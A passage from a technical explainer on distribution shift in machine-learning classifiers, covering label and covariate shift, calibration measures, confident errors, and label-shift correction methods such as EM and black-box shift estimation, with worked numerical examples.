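# Distribution shift as a cause of confident model errors, and the assumption that class-conditional inputs stay the same

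## What distribution shift is and what counts as a confident error

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data people later use it on. Statisticians and computer scientists have studied it under many names, including dataset shift, population drift and changing environments. When patterns the model learned in training weaken or vanish in the new data, the model still produces answers in the same form, often with the same apparent certainty.

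The models in this report are classifiers, which take an input x and return a label y from a fixed list. For example, a classifier might label an X-ray image as pneumonia or no pneumonia, or the text of an email as spam or not spam. Most classifiers compute a probability for each label and return the label with the highest probability. That probability is the model's confidence. A network that assigns 0.78 to "cat", 0.12 to "dog" and 0.10 to "toad" predicts "cat" with confidence 0.78.

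Developers fit a classifier to examples whose labels they know, then test it on labeled examples they held back. Both steps rely on the assumption that every example, in training and in later use, is drawn independently from the same probability distribution. If that holds, accuracy on the held-back examples is a fair estimate of accuracy in use. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a case where the assumption fails. A clinic trains a pneumonia detector in August, on X-rays from a year in which 0.1% of patients had the disease. For several months the detector flags about 0.1% of patients, but in January it flags 5%. The model has not changed, so the inputs must have. The true rate may well be above 5%, because a model fitted when pneumonia was rare will tend to favor a negative diagnosis in doubtful cases.

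### Two ways to split the joint distribution

Let p stand for the source distribution, the one the training data came from, and q for the target distribution, the one the model meets in use. Each is a joint distribution: it gives a probability to every pairing of an input with a label. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define dataset shift as any case in which the two joint distributions differ. The definition is too broad to act on. As Lipton and colleagues point out, nobody can correct a model using only unlabelled target data without some assumption about how the joint distribution changed. The usual assumptions come from the two ways in which probability theory splits a joint distribution into factors:

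p(x,y) = p(y) p(x|y) = p(x) p(y|x)

The first product describes picking a class and then an input from that class. Its factors are the class proportions, p(y), and the class-conditional distribution, p(x|y), such as the range of X-ray images among patients with pneumonia. The second product describes picking an input and then its label. Its factors are the overall mix of inputs, p(x), and the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), which a classifier is trained to estimate.

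Under label shift, the class proportions change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so q(x,y) = q(y) p(x|y). This is also called prior probability shift or target shift. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same, so q(x,y) = q(x) p(y|x). Under joint shift, neither p(x|y) nor p(y|x) can be assumed constant.

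The distribution p(x|y) can stay fixed while p(y|x) changes greatly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that throughout the year 90% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of other patients do. Among 100,000 patients at 0.1% pneumonia prevalence, 90 cough because of pneumonia and 9,990 for other reasons, so about 0.9% of those who cough have pneumonia. At 5% prevalence, 4,500 cough because of pneumonia and 9,500 for other reasons, so 32% of those who cough have it. This is pure label shift, because p(x|y) is unchanged. But the probability of pneumonia given a cough, p(y|x), is about 36 times higher, and p(x) has also changed, from 10% of patients coughing to 14%.

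Conversely, if a clinic starts to see older patients while the risk of pneumonia at each age stays the same, that is covariate shift in age. Both the share of pneumonia cases and the typical age of patients with pneumonia rise. Except in special cases, then, changing only one factor of one product changes both factors of the other.

The phrase "only the marginal changes" is therefore easy to misread. A marginal is the distribution of one variable taken alone, and there are two here, p(y) and p(x). Even specialists mix up which conditional distribution stays constant. Moreno-Torres and colleagues formally define prior probability shift with p(x|y) held constant, then restate it in their conclusion with p(y|x) held constant. Raschka, in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, calls p(y|x) the "class-conditional distribution" when defining label shift, and *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation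 Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives the same condition. The mistaken definition actually describes covariate shift, because the class proportions are the average of p(y|x) over all inputs, so if p(y|x) is constant they can change only when p(x) changes.

Concept drift, in the sense used in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), is a change in p(y|x) while p(x) stays the same. With two classes and inputs that carry any information about the class, such a change must also alter p(x|y), so it counts as a joint shift. In *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, Tasche (2026) studies factorizable joint shift, which arises when a label shift and a covariate shift occur one after the other. He notes that critics have found it insufficient for common tasks to assume only label shift or only covariate shift.

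Which assumption suits a problem depends partly on whether the label causes the inputs or the inputs determine the label. Diseases cause symptoms, so an outbreak can plausibly change how many people are ill without changing the symptoms of the illness. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give credit card fraud as the opposite case, in which the user's behaviour determines the label, and they reserve the term covariate shift for problems of that sort. The direction of causation doesn't guarantee that an assumption holds, since a new strain of a disease can bring new symptoms.

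### Confidence and calibration

Calibration is the usual account of what a model's confidence should mean. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) calls a model perfectly calibrated if, for every value c between 0 and 1, the predictions it makes with confidence c are right a fraction c of the time. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Calibration is a property of collections of predictions. As Lane (2025) observes in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, a single prediction is either right or wrong, so a confidence of 0.7 is always off by 0.3 if the prediction is right or 0.7 if it is wrong.

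The most common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts n predictions into M bins by confidence and takes the gap in each bin between a, the share of correct predictions, and c, the average confidence. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by how many predictions each bin holds (n₁ in the first bin, n₂ in the second and so on):

$$ECE = \frac{n_1\,|a_1-c_1| + n_2\,|a_2-c_2| + \dots + n_M\,|a_M-c_M|}{n}$$

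In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) groups nine predictions about cats, dogs and toads by confidence into five bins of equal width. The top bin holds three predictions, at 0.92, 0.85 and 0.83. Their average confidence is 0.867, but only two of the three are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2. The gap is 0.0625 for the four predictions between 0.6 and 0.8, and 0.045 for the two between 0.4 and 0.6. The average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin, is 0.104.

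A known defect of ECE is that it depends on how the predictions are binned. Splitting the same nine predictions into ten bins, each including its upper edge, raises the ECE to about 0.18, though the model is the same. A model can also have a low ECE without being useful. Pavlovic gives the example of ten animals, seven of them cats, and a model that answers "cat" every time with confidence 0.7, which gives it an ECE of zero.

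For this reason many researchers also report the Brier score, which takes the whole list of probabilities into account. For N predictions over K classes, with c the probability given to a class and y equal to 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, it is

$$BS = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(c_{ik}-y_{ik})^2$$

In this form the Brier score runs from 0, for a model that is always certain and always right, to 1; the original version for two classes ran to 2. Pavlovic's nine predictions score about 0.20. Before division by nine, a cat recognised at 0.85 adds 0.015 to the total, while a dog labelled "toad" at 0.92 adds 0.59. The score combines a term for miscalibration, a term for how well the model tells cases apart (its resolution), and a term for how unpredictable the data are. Better resolution lowers the score, so the model that always answers "cat" scores worse for having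 none, even though it has no miscalibration.

Guo and colleagues found an ECE of 16.5% for a 110-layer image network on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small pictures in 100 classes. Most of their other models had an ECE between 4% and 10%. The miscalibration was mainly overconfidence. Temperature scaling, a very simple fix, reduced the 16.5% to 1.3%. It divides the network's raw scores by a single number, fitted on held-out data, before turning them into probabilities.

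More recent image models can be underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) measured an ECE of 0.094 for ConvNeXt on familiar data, where the network was underconfident. More important here, calibration is relative to a distribution. Guo and colleagues assume that the data used to fit the temperature and the data used to test it come from the same source, and a model calibrated on p is not guaranteed to be calibrated on q.

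### Errors above a threshold

A confident error is a wrong prediction whose confidence exceeds a stated threshold. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) calls such errors unknown unknowns and calls low-confidence errors known unknowns. Pavlovic's nine predictions include both kinds. The dog labelled "toad" at 0.92 is a confident error under any threshold below 0.92, and a cat labelled "dog" at 0.51 is a low-confidence error.

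The distinction between confident and uncertain errors matters because people build safeguards that rely on the model's confidence. A hospital can send every case with confidence below 0.9 to a doctor, who will then review the uncertain errors but not the confident ones. A common way to choose new training data, which is to have people label the cases where the model is least certain, misses confident errors for the same reason.

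Even a perfectly calibrated model makes some confident errors. If it makes 10,000 predictions at 95% confidence, about 500 will be wrong, and a model with no errors at that confidence would be underconfident. A few striking mistakes are therefore not enough to show that something is wrong; the model must make more errors than its stated confidence implies.

But good calibration on average can also hide a serious fault. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions at 95% confidence and 50 are wrong, and all 50 are for pictures of one kind of animal, which the model never gets right. Its overall accuracy matches its confidence, but its accuracy for that kind of animal is zero. Lane describes a diagram designed to detect this sort of cancellation by dividing the cases at each confidence level into two groups by their features and comparing the groups' accuracy. How many confident errors there are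 is therefore a separate question from where they lie in feature space. The coordinates of this space are the measured or learned features of an input, so similar inputs are close together.

### How the causes map onto the formulas

Biased collection is the most flexible of the common causes. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe it with a variable s that equals 1 when a case enters the training set. If q is the population in which the model will work, then

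p(x,y) = q(x,y) P(s=1|x,y) / P(s=1)

and everything depends on what drives the selection. When the chance of entering depends on nothing, the sample is fair and there is no shift. A chance that depends only on the class can produce label shift; this happens when collectors take fewer examples of a class that is expensive to obtain. If the chance depends only on the input, the result can be covariate shift. Selection that depends on both can produce any kind of shift, and where the chance falls to zero a whole subgroup drops out of the training data.

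Class imbalance is an uneven p(y). It is not in itself a distribution shift, though people often mistake it for one. If one transaction in a thousand is fraudulent both in the training data and in use, the imbalance may make learning hard, but nothing has shifted. A balanced training set, on the other hand, can be the source of a shift. In Raschka's spam filter example, half of the training messages are spam, but only 10% of real-world messages are.

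Any of the factors can change over time. An epidemic raises p(y) for the disease. Heavier traffic changes p(x) for a signal controller by changing the vehicle counts it receives. Spammers change p(x|spam) when they rewrite their messages to get past a filter, and an organisation changes p(y|x) when it redefines spam. Knowing when the data was collected is therefore not enough to determine which assumption is safe.

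Lakkaraju and colleagues illustrate biased collection with an example that clearly shows how it differs from label shift. In the training set for a cat-and-dog classifier, all the dogs are black and all the cats are white or brown. Nose shape, whiskers and eye shape might help the model tell them apart, but colour alone separates the two classes perfectly, so the model may come to rely only on colour. It would then classify a white dog as a cat with high confidence.

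In the source distribution, the probability that a dog is white, p(white|dog), is zero. In use it is positive, perhaps 0.3. The class-conditional distribution of dogs has changed, but label shift requires it to stay the same. The error would remain even if the class proportions did not change, with dogs making up half of the animals in both distributions. The standard correction for label shift would not help much, because it rescales each class's probability by the ratio of its new proportion to its old one, and a probability near zero stays near zero under any moderate rescaling.

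Whether the example is a covariate shift depends on what counts as the input x. If x is colour alone, p(dog|white) rises from zero to a positive value, so p(y|x) changes as well as p(x), and the shift is a joint one. If x is the whole picture, p(y|x) arguably stays the same, because a white dog can be recognised as a dog by its nose and whiskers. However, the training set contained no white dogs from which a model could learn this.

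## When only the class proportions change

The classifier that mistook a white dog for a cat failed because the range of dogs had changed. Label shift excludes such changes by assuming that only the class proportions change, while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. If this assumption holds exactly, anyone who knows the old and new class proportions can calculate the error in a model's probabilities and correct them without retraining the model.

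### Correcting a probability for new proportions

In the source distribution, Bayes' rule gives p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x). In the target distribution it gives q(y|x) = p(x|y) q(y) / q(x), where p(x|y) appears again because label shift leaves it unchanged. Solving the source equation for p(x|y) and substituting the result into the target equation yields

q(y|x) = p(y|x) × q(y)/p(y) × p(x)/q(x)

The last factor has the same value for every class, so one can drop it and rescale the results to sum to one:

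$$q(y|x) = \frac{p(y|x)\,q(y)/p(y)}{\sum_{j} p(j|x)\,q(j)/p(j)}$$

This formula was already well known when Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker built an estimation method on it in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002).

With two classes the correction is simpler still in terms of odds, the probability of one class divided by the probability of the other. Taking logarithms gives

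$$\log\frac{q(1|x)}{q(0|x)} = \log\frac{p(1|x)}{p(0|x)} + \log\frac{q(1)\,p(0)}{q(0)\,p(1)}$$

The last term doesn't contain x. Every input's log-odds therefore move by the same constant, whatever the input looks like.

Suppose for now that the true prevalence in Lipton and colleagues' pneumonia story rises from 0.1% to 5%. The odds of pneumonia for a random patient go from 1:999 to 1:19, so every patient's odds increase by a factor of 999/19, or about 53. Consider a patient whom the detector classifies as healthy with 95% confidence. That patient's odds of pneumonia rise from 1:19 to about 2.8:1, a 73% chance. If the detector was calibrated in August, 95 of every 100 patients with that score were healthy then, but only about 27 are in January.

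The same shift makes the detector's positive predictions underconfident. A patient scored at 50% now has a 98% chance of pneumonia. In general, label shift makes a two-class model overconfident when it predicts the class that has become rarer and underconfident when it predicts the class that has become more common.

All this arithmetic takes the source probabilities to be right. If the detector was miscalibrated in August, the correction carries the old error along.

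### What stays the same and what changes

Alsulaimawi (2026), in *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks*, starts from a classical fact about the likelihood ratio, p(x|y=1)/p(x|y=0), which measures how much likelier an input is under one class than under the other. It contains no class proportions, so label shift can't alter it. The best decision rule is to predict class 1 when

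likelihood ratio > (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × q(0)/q(1)

When the class proportions change, only the right-hand side changes, so a calibrated two-class model can be corrected by adjusting its threshold. Its ranking of inputs from least to most likely positive stays the same, because every input's log-odds shift by the same constant. With three or more classes, the ranking of inputs by their probability of one particular class can change. The log-odds between any two classes still shift by a constant, but the rescaling of that class's probability depends on which other classes each input resembles.

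The error rates within each class also stay the same. Lipton and colleagues prove this by noting that a fixed model's prediction depends on the true class only through the input, and that the distribution of inputs within each class has not changed. The true positive rate (the share of sick patients the model flags) and the false positive rate (the share of healthy patients it flags) are therefore constant at any fixed threshold. The confusion matrix, which shows how often the model gives each answer, is also constant if one computes it separately for each true class. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, infer from this that overall accuracy can't fall below the model's accuracy on its worst class, however the proportions change.

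Precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, and calibration can both get much worse while other measures stay the same, as an invented example shows. Suppose a blood measurement follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 in both groups, centred on 0 for healthy people and on 4 for sick people. A model learns the correct probabilities from a training set that is half healthy and half sick, and a hospital then uses it on a population in which 1% are sick.

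| Quantity | 50% sick | 1% sick |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate at a score of 0.5 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| False positive rate at a score of 0.5 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Accuracy at a score of 0.5 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Precision at a score of 0.5 | 97.7% | 30% |
| Share correct among people scored 0.90 to 0.99 | 96% | 21% |
| Score at which both classes are equally likely | 0.50 | 0.99 |

Accuracy doesn't change here because the two groups happen to have equal error rates. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would not notice that 70% of its positive results were now false.

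The share of cases that pass a confidence threshold changes too. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) gives the example of a bank that sends a customer's message to a human whenever its routing model is less than 90% confident. If complaints rise from one message in ten to four in ten after a service outage, the bank can no longer assume that the threshold sends the intended share of messages to staff, or that the messages above it are as safe to leave to the model as before.

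### Where the confident errors lie

The predicted odds from a model trained on balanced classes equal the likelihood ratio. A score of 0.95 means odds of 19:1. At 1% prevalence, the prior odds are 1:99, so the corrected odds are 19/99, or about 0.19, which is a probability of 16%.

By the same arithmetic, a positive prediction with at least 90% confidence requires a likelihood ratio of at least 9. After the shift, an input is more likely negative than positive if its ratio is below 99. Confident positive predictions with ratios between 9 and 99, or scores between 0.90 and 0.99, are therefore now wrong more often than right. An input with a ratio far above 99, such as 5,000, is still almost certainly positive.

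Inputs in the band resemble positives more than negatives, but a small fraction of negatives fall in it too, and there are now 99 negatives for every positive. In the blood-test example, the band runs from 2.55 to 3.15, which is between the centres of the two groups and closer to that of the sick group. Among 100,000 people, it contains 453 healthy people and 124 sick ones. Only 81 other healthy people have measurements above the band, so it holds about 85% of the false positives the model makes with at least 90% confidence.

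The pneumonia detector makes the opposite error. It classifies some patients as healthy with at least 90% confidence when they now more likely have pneumonia. Their likelihood ratios are between 19 and 111, which were too low in August to outweigh the 999:1 odds against the disease.

Label shift alone can therefore concentrate confident errors in one part of feature space, a strip along the boundary where the classes overlap, on the side of the class that has become rarer. The inputs in this strip need not share a describable feature such as white fur. A cluster of errors far from the boundary would be evidence of something other than a change in class proportions.

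### Estimating the new proportions with expectation maximization

The correction needs q(y), the class proportions in deployment, where the true labels are unknown. Counting the model's predictions can give the wrong proportions, because the count includes false positives and leaves out false negatives. Saerens and colleagues proposed alternating between correcting the probabilities and re-estimating the proportions. Their method is an instance of expectation maximization (EM), a general technique for fitting a statistical model when part of the data is hidden.

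The method starts with the guess that the target proportions equal the source proportions. It uses this guess in the formula above to correct the probabilities for every target case, then takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the new guess. It repeats these two steps until the guess stops changing. No round makes the target inputs less probable under the estimated proportions.

Suppose a calibrated model trained on balanced classes gives every input a score of either 0.9 or 0.1, and that in a new sample of ten cases, two score 0.9 and eight score 0.1. The average score is 0.26, so the estimated prevalence drops from 0.5 to 0.26. Correcting the original scores for this prevalence turns 0.9 into 0.76 and 0.1 into 0.04, which lowers the average to 0.18. The next round gives 0.15, and the estimate settles at 0.125. The two scores of 0.9 are then corrected to 0.56, only slightly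 better than even odds.

Saerens and colleagues tested the method on Ringnorm, an artificial dataset with 20 features and two classes. They trained a small neural network on 500 cases of each class and applied it to test sets of 1,000 cases in which the share of the first class ranged from 10% to 90%. They repeated the experiment ten times, and EM never needed more than five rounds. When the true share was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% on average, while an older method based on the confusion matrix estimated 18.1%. When the true share was 90%, EM estimated 85.6% and the older method 80.9%. Both methods' estimates were closer than the true share to the training share of 50%.

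Correcting the network's outputs with the EM estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6% at a share of 10%, close to the 94.0% obtained with the true proportions. When nothing had shifted, the correction lowered accuracy only slightly, from 87.0% to 86.9%. They also proposed a statistical test for whether the proportions had changed, which gave a significant result in all ten runs at every shifted share and in none of the ten at 50%. An earlier study by the same group, *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Latinne et al., 2001), reported a 5.8% increase in the classification rate of a logistic regression model that labelled maps from remote sensing data.

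EM relies on the model's probabilities, so errors in them affect its estimates. The choice of p(y) in the formula also matters when calibration is poor. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) explains that Saerens and colleagues used the true class proportions of the training data, while later researchers used the average of the model's calibrated probabilities on labelled source data. The two agree for a perfectly calibrated model. Zhang and colleagues found that simple counting worked better when the model was uncalibrated or only lightly calibrated.

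### Black-box shift estimation

Lipton and colleagues took a route that doesn't require trustworthy probabilities. Their method, black-box shift estimation or BBSE, uses the model's error rates, which anyone can measure on labelled source data and which label shift leaves unchanged within each class. For each possible prediction ŷ,

$$q(\hat{y}) = \sum_{y} p(\hat{y}|y)\,q(y) = \sum_{y} p(\hat{y},y)\,w(y), \qquad w(y)=\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

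The left side is the share of target cases that receive each prediction, which can be counted without labels. The terms p(ŷ,y) come from the confusion matrix on held-out source data. The only unknowns are the ratios w(y), one per class, and there is one equation per possible prediction.

The pneumonia clinic can serve as an example, with invented error rates. Suppose that of 100,000 held-out patients from the source year, 100 had pneumonia and the detector flagged 60 of them. It also flagged 40 of the 99,900 others, so it flagged 0.1% in all, as in the story. In January it flags 5%. The two equations are

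0.0006 w(1) + 0.0004 w(0) = 0.05

0.0004 w(1) + 0.9986 w(0) = 0.95

The solution is w(1) = 82.7 and w(0) = 0.918. Multiplying w(1) by the old prevalence of 0.1% gives a new prevalence of 8.3%. This is higher than the flagged 5%, as Lipton and colleagues suspected, because the detector misses 40% of cases. The patient with a score of 5% now has an 83% probability of disease, rather than 73%.

The method assumes a pure label shift. Every class in the target must also occur in the source, since reweighting cannot recover a class with no examples. The confusion matrix must also be invertible, so that the equations have exactly one solution. The model may be biased, inaccurate or uncalibrated, as long as its predictions differ enough between classes to make the matrix invertible.

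With two classes the solution reduces to

q(1) = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

and the danger is plain. If a model flags 52% of sick patients and 48% of healthy ones, the denominator is 0.04, and an error of one percentage point in the flagged share moves the estimated prevalence by 25 points. When the two rates are equal the matrix is singular and the flagged share carries no information about prevalence.

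Lipton and colleagues express the general case as an error bound. With n labelled source examples, m unlabelled target examples, k classes and a constant C, the squared error of the estimated ratios satisfies, with high probability,

$$\|\hat{w}-w\|^2 \le \frac{C}{\sigma_{min}^2}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2\log n}{n}+\frac{k\log m}{m}\right)$$

Here σ_min is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, which measures how close the matrix is to having no inverse. The error shrinks with more data, grows with the size of the shift, and becomes very large as σ_min approaches zero.

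The value of σ_min also depends on how rare a class is in the source data, even if the model is good. The bound applies only when n exceeds 80 log n divided by σ_min². For the invented clinic, where 0.1% of source patients had pneumonia, that means about five billion labelled patients. With the same detector and a balanced source set, about 10,000 would be enough. The theorem requires far more data than is needed in practice. Even with only 100 sick patients to measure the 60% detection rate, sampling error in that rate would typically move the estimate of 8.3% by less than a percentage point. Still, the theorem supports the paper's advice to build a training set with equal classes when possible and correct the model's output later.

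When the matrix is nearly singular, they suggest using the model's probabilities instead of its hard predictions, merging classes that it can't separate, or solving the equations approximately with a pseudo-inverse. Their algorithm makes no correction if σ_min is below a set limit. Sampling noise can also make the ratios for rare classes negative, and they replace these negative ratios with zero.

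Their main experiments simulated label shift on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes. To test detection, they removed some of the 5s from the MNIST training and validation sets and compared the model's predictions on validation and test data. Under the three assumptions, the mix of predictions changes if and only if the class proportions do. The test's false alarm rate stayed under control, and with half of the 5s removed, it detected the shift more reliably than a leading method that compared the images themselves. Training the classifier for longer made detection easier. However, the mix of predictions can also change when the inputs within a class change, so a change in the mix doesn't prove label shift.

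To test estimation on MNIST, Lipton and colleagues drew new class proportions at random and compared BBSE with kernel mean matching, which looks for class weights that make the source images match the target images. BBSE's error fell faster as the dataset grew. Kernel mean matching became too slow beyond about 8,000 examples, because its running time grows with the cube of their number. BBSE did worse than the baseline on very small datasets, where setting aside half of the labelled data to measure the confusion matrix is a serious loss. On CIFAR-10, retraining with each example weighted by its estimated ratio was more accurate than training without weights. Because a correction can damage a model when nothing has shifted, they recommend testing for a shift first.

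In 2002, Saerens and colleagues described the confusion-matrix method as the standard procedure, and Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used it in 1966. Their paper added the error bound, the detection test and the demonstration that the method works with neural networks on images.

### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work examines when each method is reliable. Zhang and colleagues compared three estimators on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network: EM, a regularised version of BBSE, and their own method, LEIP. LEIP treats predictions above a confidence cutoff as correct and counts their classes. It then goes through the remaining predictions in order of decreasing confidence, corrects each using the class proportions counted so far, and adds the resulting label to the count. A final pass corrects all the predictions. The table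 gives the mean squared error of the estimated ratios, in thousandths, for severe shifts and 2,500 validation examples.

| Calibration before estimation | Regularised BBSE | EM | LEIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.27 | 14.06 | 12.62 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.03 | 9.53 | 7.57 |
| Temperature scaling with an offset per class | 4.66 | 3.16 | 2.07 |
| Vector scaling | 4.07 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

EM depends heavily on good calibration, while the confusion-matrix method is hardly affected by it. Plain temperature scaling is not enough for EM, probably because EM averages the probabilities for each class, and a single scaling number can't remove a bias towards particular classes. Counting the model's predictions without any correction gave an error of 50.1. LEIP did best in most settings with good calibration, though it did slightly worse than EM on MNIST with plain temperature scaling. LEIP starts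 by treating confident predictions as almost always correct, which was reasonable for this network but may not be for others. In the blood-test example, only 21% of people scored between 0.90 and 0.99 were sick.

The results change when the training classes are very unequal in size. Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, trained networks on versions of CIFAR-100 in which the most common class had up to about 50 times as many examples as the rarest. They measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the estimated and true proportions, which is zero when the two agree. In one of the most unequal settings, the divergence was 2.26 for BBSE and 0.34 for EM, and accuracy after correction was 45.1% with BBSE and 52.9% with EM. This looks like the near-singular failure that the error bound predicts. On a similarly unequal version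 of ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, EM had the higher divergence, at 1.58 compared with 0.35 for BBSE.

Hu and Barria's own method, FMAPLS, adds a probability distribution over plausible class proportions to EM and adjusts it as it runs. In the same ImageNet setting, it scored 0.18, with 52.8% accuracy against 50.9% for BBSE and 46.0% for EM. On the least imbalanced version of CIFAR-100, it roughly halved EM's divergence but did not improve accuracy (68.3% against EM's 68.5%). Better estimates of the proportions change few predictions when most inputs are far from the decision boundary.

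*Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis* (2026) uses more of the model's output than BBSE, which counts predicted labels. The paper's method estimates how the full list of probabilities is distributed within each source class, then looks for the mixture of those distributions that best matches the target data.

All these methods work on a batch of target cases, but class proportions often drift while a model is in use. Averaging over a long stretch of recent data reduces noise but makes the estimate stale. Hu and Barria's online version updates its estimate after every case. The estimate settled after roughly 1,500 to 2,000 cases on CIFAR-100 and 10,000 or more on ImageNet, and settings that made it settle faster left larger errors.

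Alsulaimawi's online method keeps the likelihood ratios fixed and adjusts only the threshold. When the share of positives jumped from 3% to 12%, its estimate of that share caught up after about 30 to 50 cases. On Mammography, a medical dataset with 42 negatives for each positive, positives became four times rarer than in training. The method reached an F1 score (which combines precision and the true positive rate) of 0.68, versus 0.61 for BBSE and 0.28 for an unadjusted network. With no shift, it led the strongest baselines by one to three points. Its advantage depends on calibration, and BBSE did better once the expected calibration error passed about 0.20.

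That method's estimate is questionable because it relies partly on the share of recent inputs with a likelihood ratio above 1. This share equals the true prevalence only if there are as many false positives as false negatives, and when positives are rare, there are usually more false positives. BBSE is designed to remove this bias.

*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) examined several methods that adapt CLIP, a model that matches images with text, while it is in use. The methods' performance stayed relatively stable under label shift, but they did not use the information in the changed class proportions.

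### What a correction achieves

A good estimate of q(y) doesn't always lead to a model that its users prefer. Zhang and colleagues used the estimated proportions to adjust their classifier's probabilities. Under severe shift, accuracy rose slightly, but the average true positive rate across classes fell substantially. Under milder shifts, accuracy didn't change significantly. They conclude that current methods for adapting classifiers are not consistently effective.

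The formula should produce part of that fall, though. In the blood-test example, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99 cuts the total number of errors among 100,000 people from 2,275 to about 280, but the number of sick people the model misses rises from 23 to 197. The 0.99 threshold is best if all errors are equally bad. A hospital that considers a missed case 20 times as bad as a false alarm should put the threshold at a likelihood ratio of 99/20, a score of about 0.83. The corrected probabilities are right in both cases, but the threshold has to reflect how bad each kind of error is.

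Weights like those Lipton and colleagues used for retraining may also lose their effect on deep networks as training goes on, according to earlier research cited by Zhang and colleagues. Rescaling the outputs avoids this problem.

The ratios q(y)/p(y) can also correct prediction sets, which are sets of possible answers built to contain the true one at a chosen rate. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift*, simulated a regression problem, where y is a number rather than a class, and shifted the distribution of y by a known amount. Under the largest shift, sets designed for 90% coverage contained the true value only 83.9% of the time. Weighting the calibration examples by q(y)/p(y) brought coverage back to 90%. In practice, one would have to estimate the ratios, and errors in the estimates would affect coverage.

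Iqbal and colleagues give some idea of how much label shift matters compared with ordinary miscalibration. They tested Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to options the user supplies, on five text datasets whose class proportions they changed by resampling. Jev has no training data for the task, so p(y) is unknown, and they used its average prediction on unlabelled development examples instead. EM with this substitute reduced Jev's expected calibration error under shift by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech, but had no significant effect on the other three datasets. Recalibrating on labelled examples reduced the error much further.

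On the hate speech dataset, even without any shift, Jev gave at least 90% confidence to 45.5% of the test examples, and only 67.4% of those predictions were correct. Confident errors therefore made up about 15% of all test examples. EM can't repair such a model because it rescales probabilities that were already wrong.

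## When only the mix of inputs changes

Corrections for label shift assume that a model's probabilities were correct on the source distribution and adjust them for the new one. Under covariate shift, p(y|x) stays the same, so a model that had learned it exactly would need no adjustment. Of the inputs it scored at 0.90, 90% would belong to the predicted class however the mix changed. A mix with more hard cases would lower its accuracy and its average confidence by the same amount.

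If a model becomes overconfident under covariate shift, its probabilities must have differed from p(y|x) before the shift. Tests on held-out source data can miss differences that cancel out in an average, affect few source inputs, or lie where the source has no inputs.

### Inputs that share a score

Suppose a model gives a score of 0.90 to inputs from two regions of feature space, and its predictions are right 98% of the time in region A and 50% of the time in region B. If the source distribution has five of these inputs from A for every one from B, accuracy at that score is (5 × 0.98 + 0.50)/6 = 0.90, so the model looks perfectly calibrated there. If the mix is reversed, accuracy falls to (0.98 + 5 × 0.50)/6 = 0.58, while the score stays at 0.90.

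| Among 6,000 predictions scored 0.90 | Source: 5,000 A, 1,000 B | Target: 1,000 A, 5,000 B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in region A | 100 | 20 |
| Errors in region B | 500 | 2,500 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 58% |

Nothing has changed within either region. Region B already held five of every six errors at this score, but it had too few inputs to lower the average accuracy much. A shift away from region B would make the model underconfident, since accuracy at this score can range from 50% to 98% depending on the mix.

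Temperature scaling can't repair the fault, because it gives two inputs with equal scores the same new score. Recalibrating on labelled target data would lower the scores in both regions to 0.58. The average would be right again, but the model would be 40 points underconfident in A and still 8 points overconfident in B. A repair has to use the features that separate the two regions.

Other averages over source data have the same weakness. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, note that a model's average loss on source data is a biased estimate of its loss on the target, so training that minimises source loss doesn't necessarily make target loss small.

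### Models that fit best where the data were dense

A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces p(y|x). Such a model must be wrong on some inputs, and ordinary training concentrates the errors where source inputs are rare, because errors there add least to the average training loss.

Suppose an illness affects 20% of a clinic's young patients, 80% of the middle-aged and 20% of the old. The clinic fits a logistic regression. Its log-odds must change by the same amount from each age group to the next, so it can't represent a risk that rises and then falls. Only 2% of the training patients are old, but the three groups are equally common where the clinic will use the model.

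| Age group | True rate | Share of source | Prediction of the ordinary fit | Share of target | Prediction of the weighted fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 20% | 49% | 23% | 33% | 40% |
| Middle-aged | 80% | 49% | 74% | 33% | 40% |
| Old | 20% | 2% | 96% | 33% | 40% |

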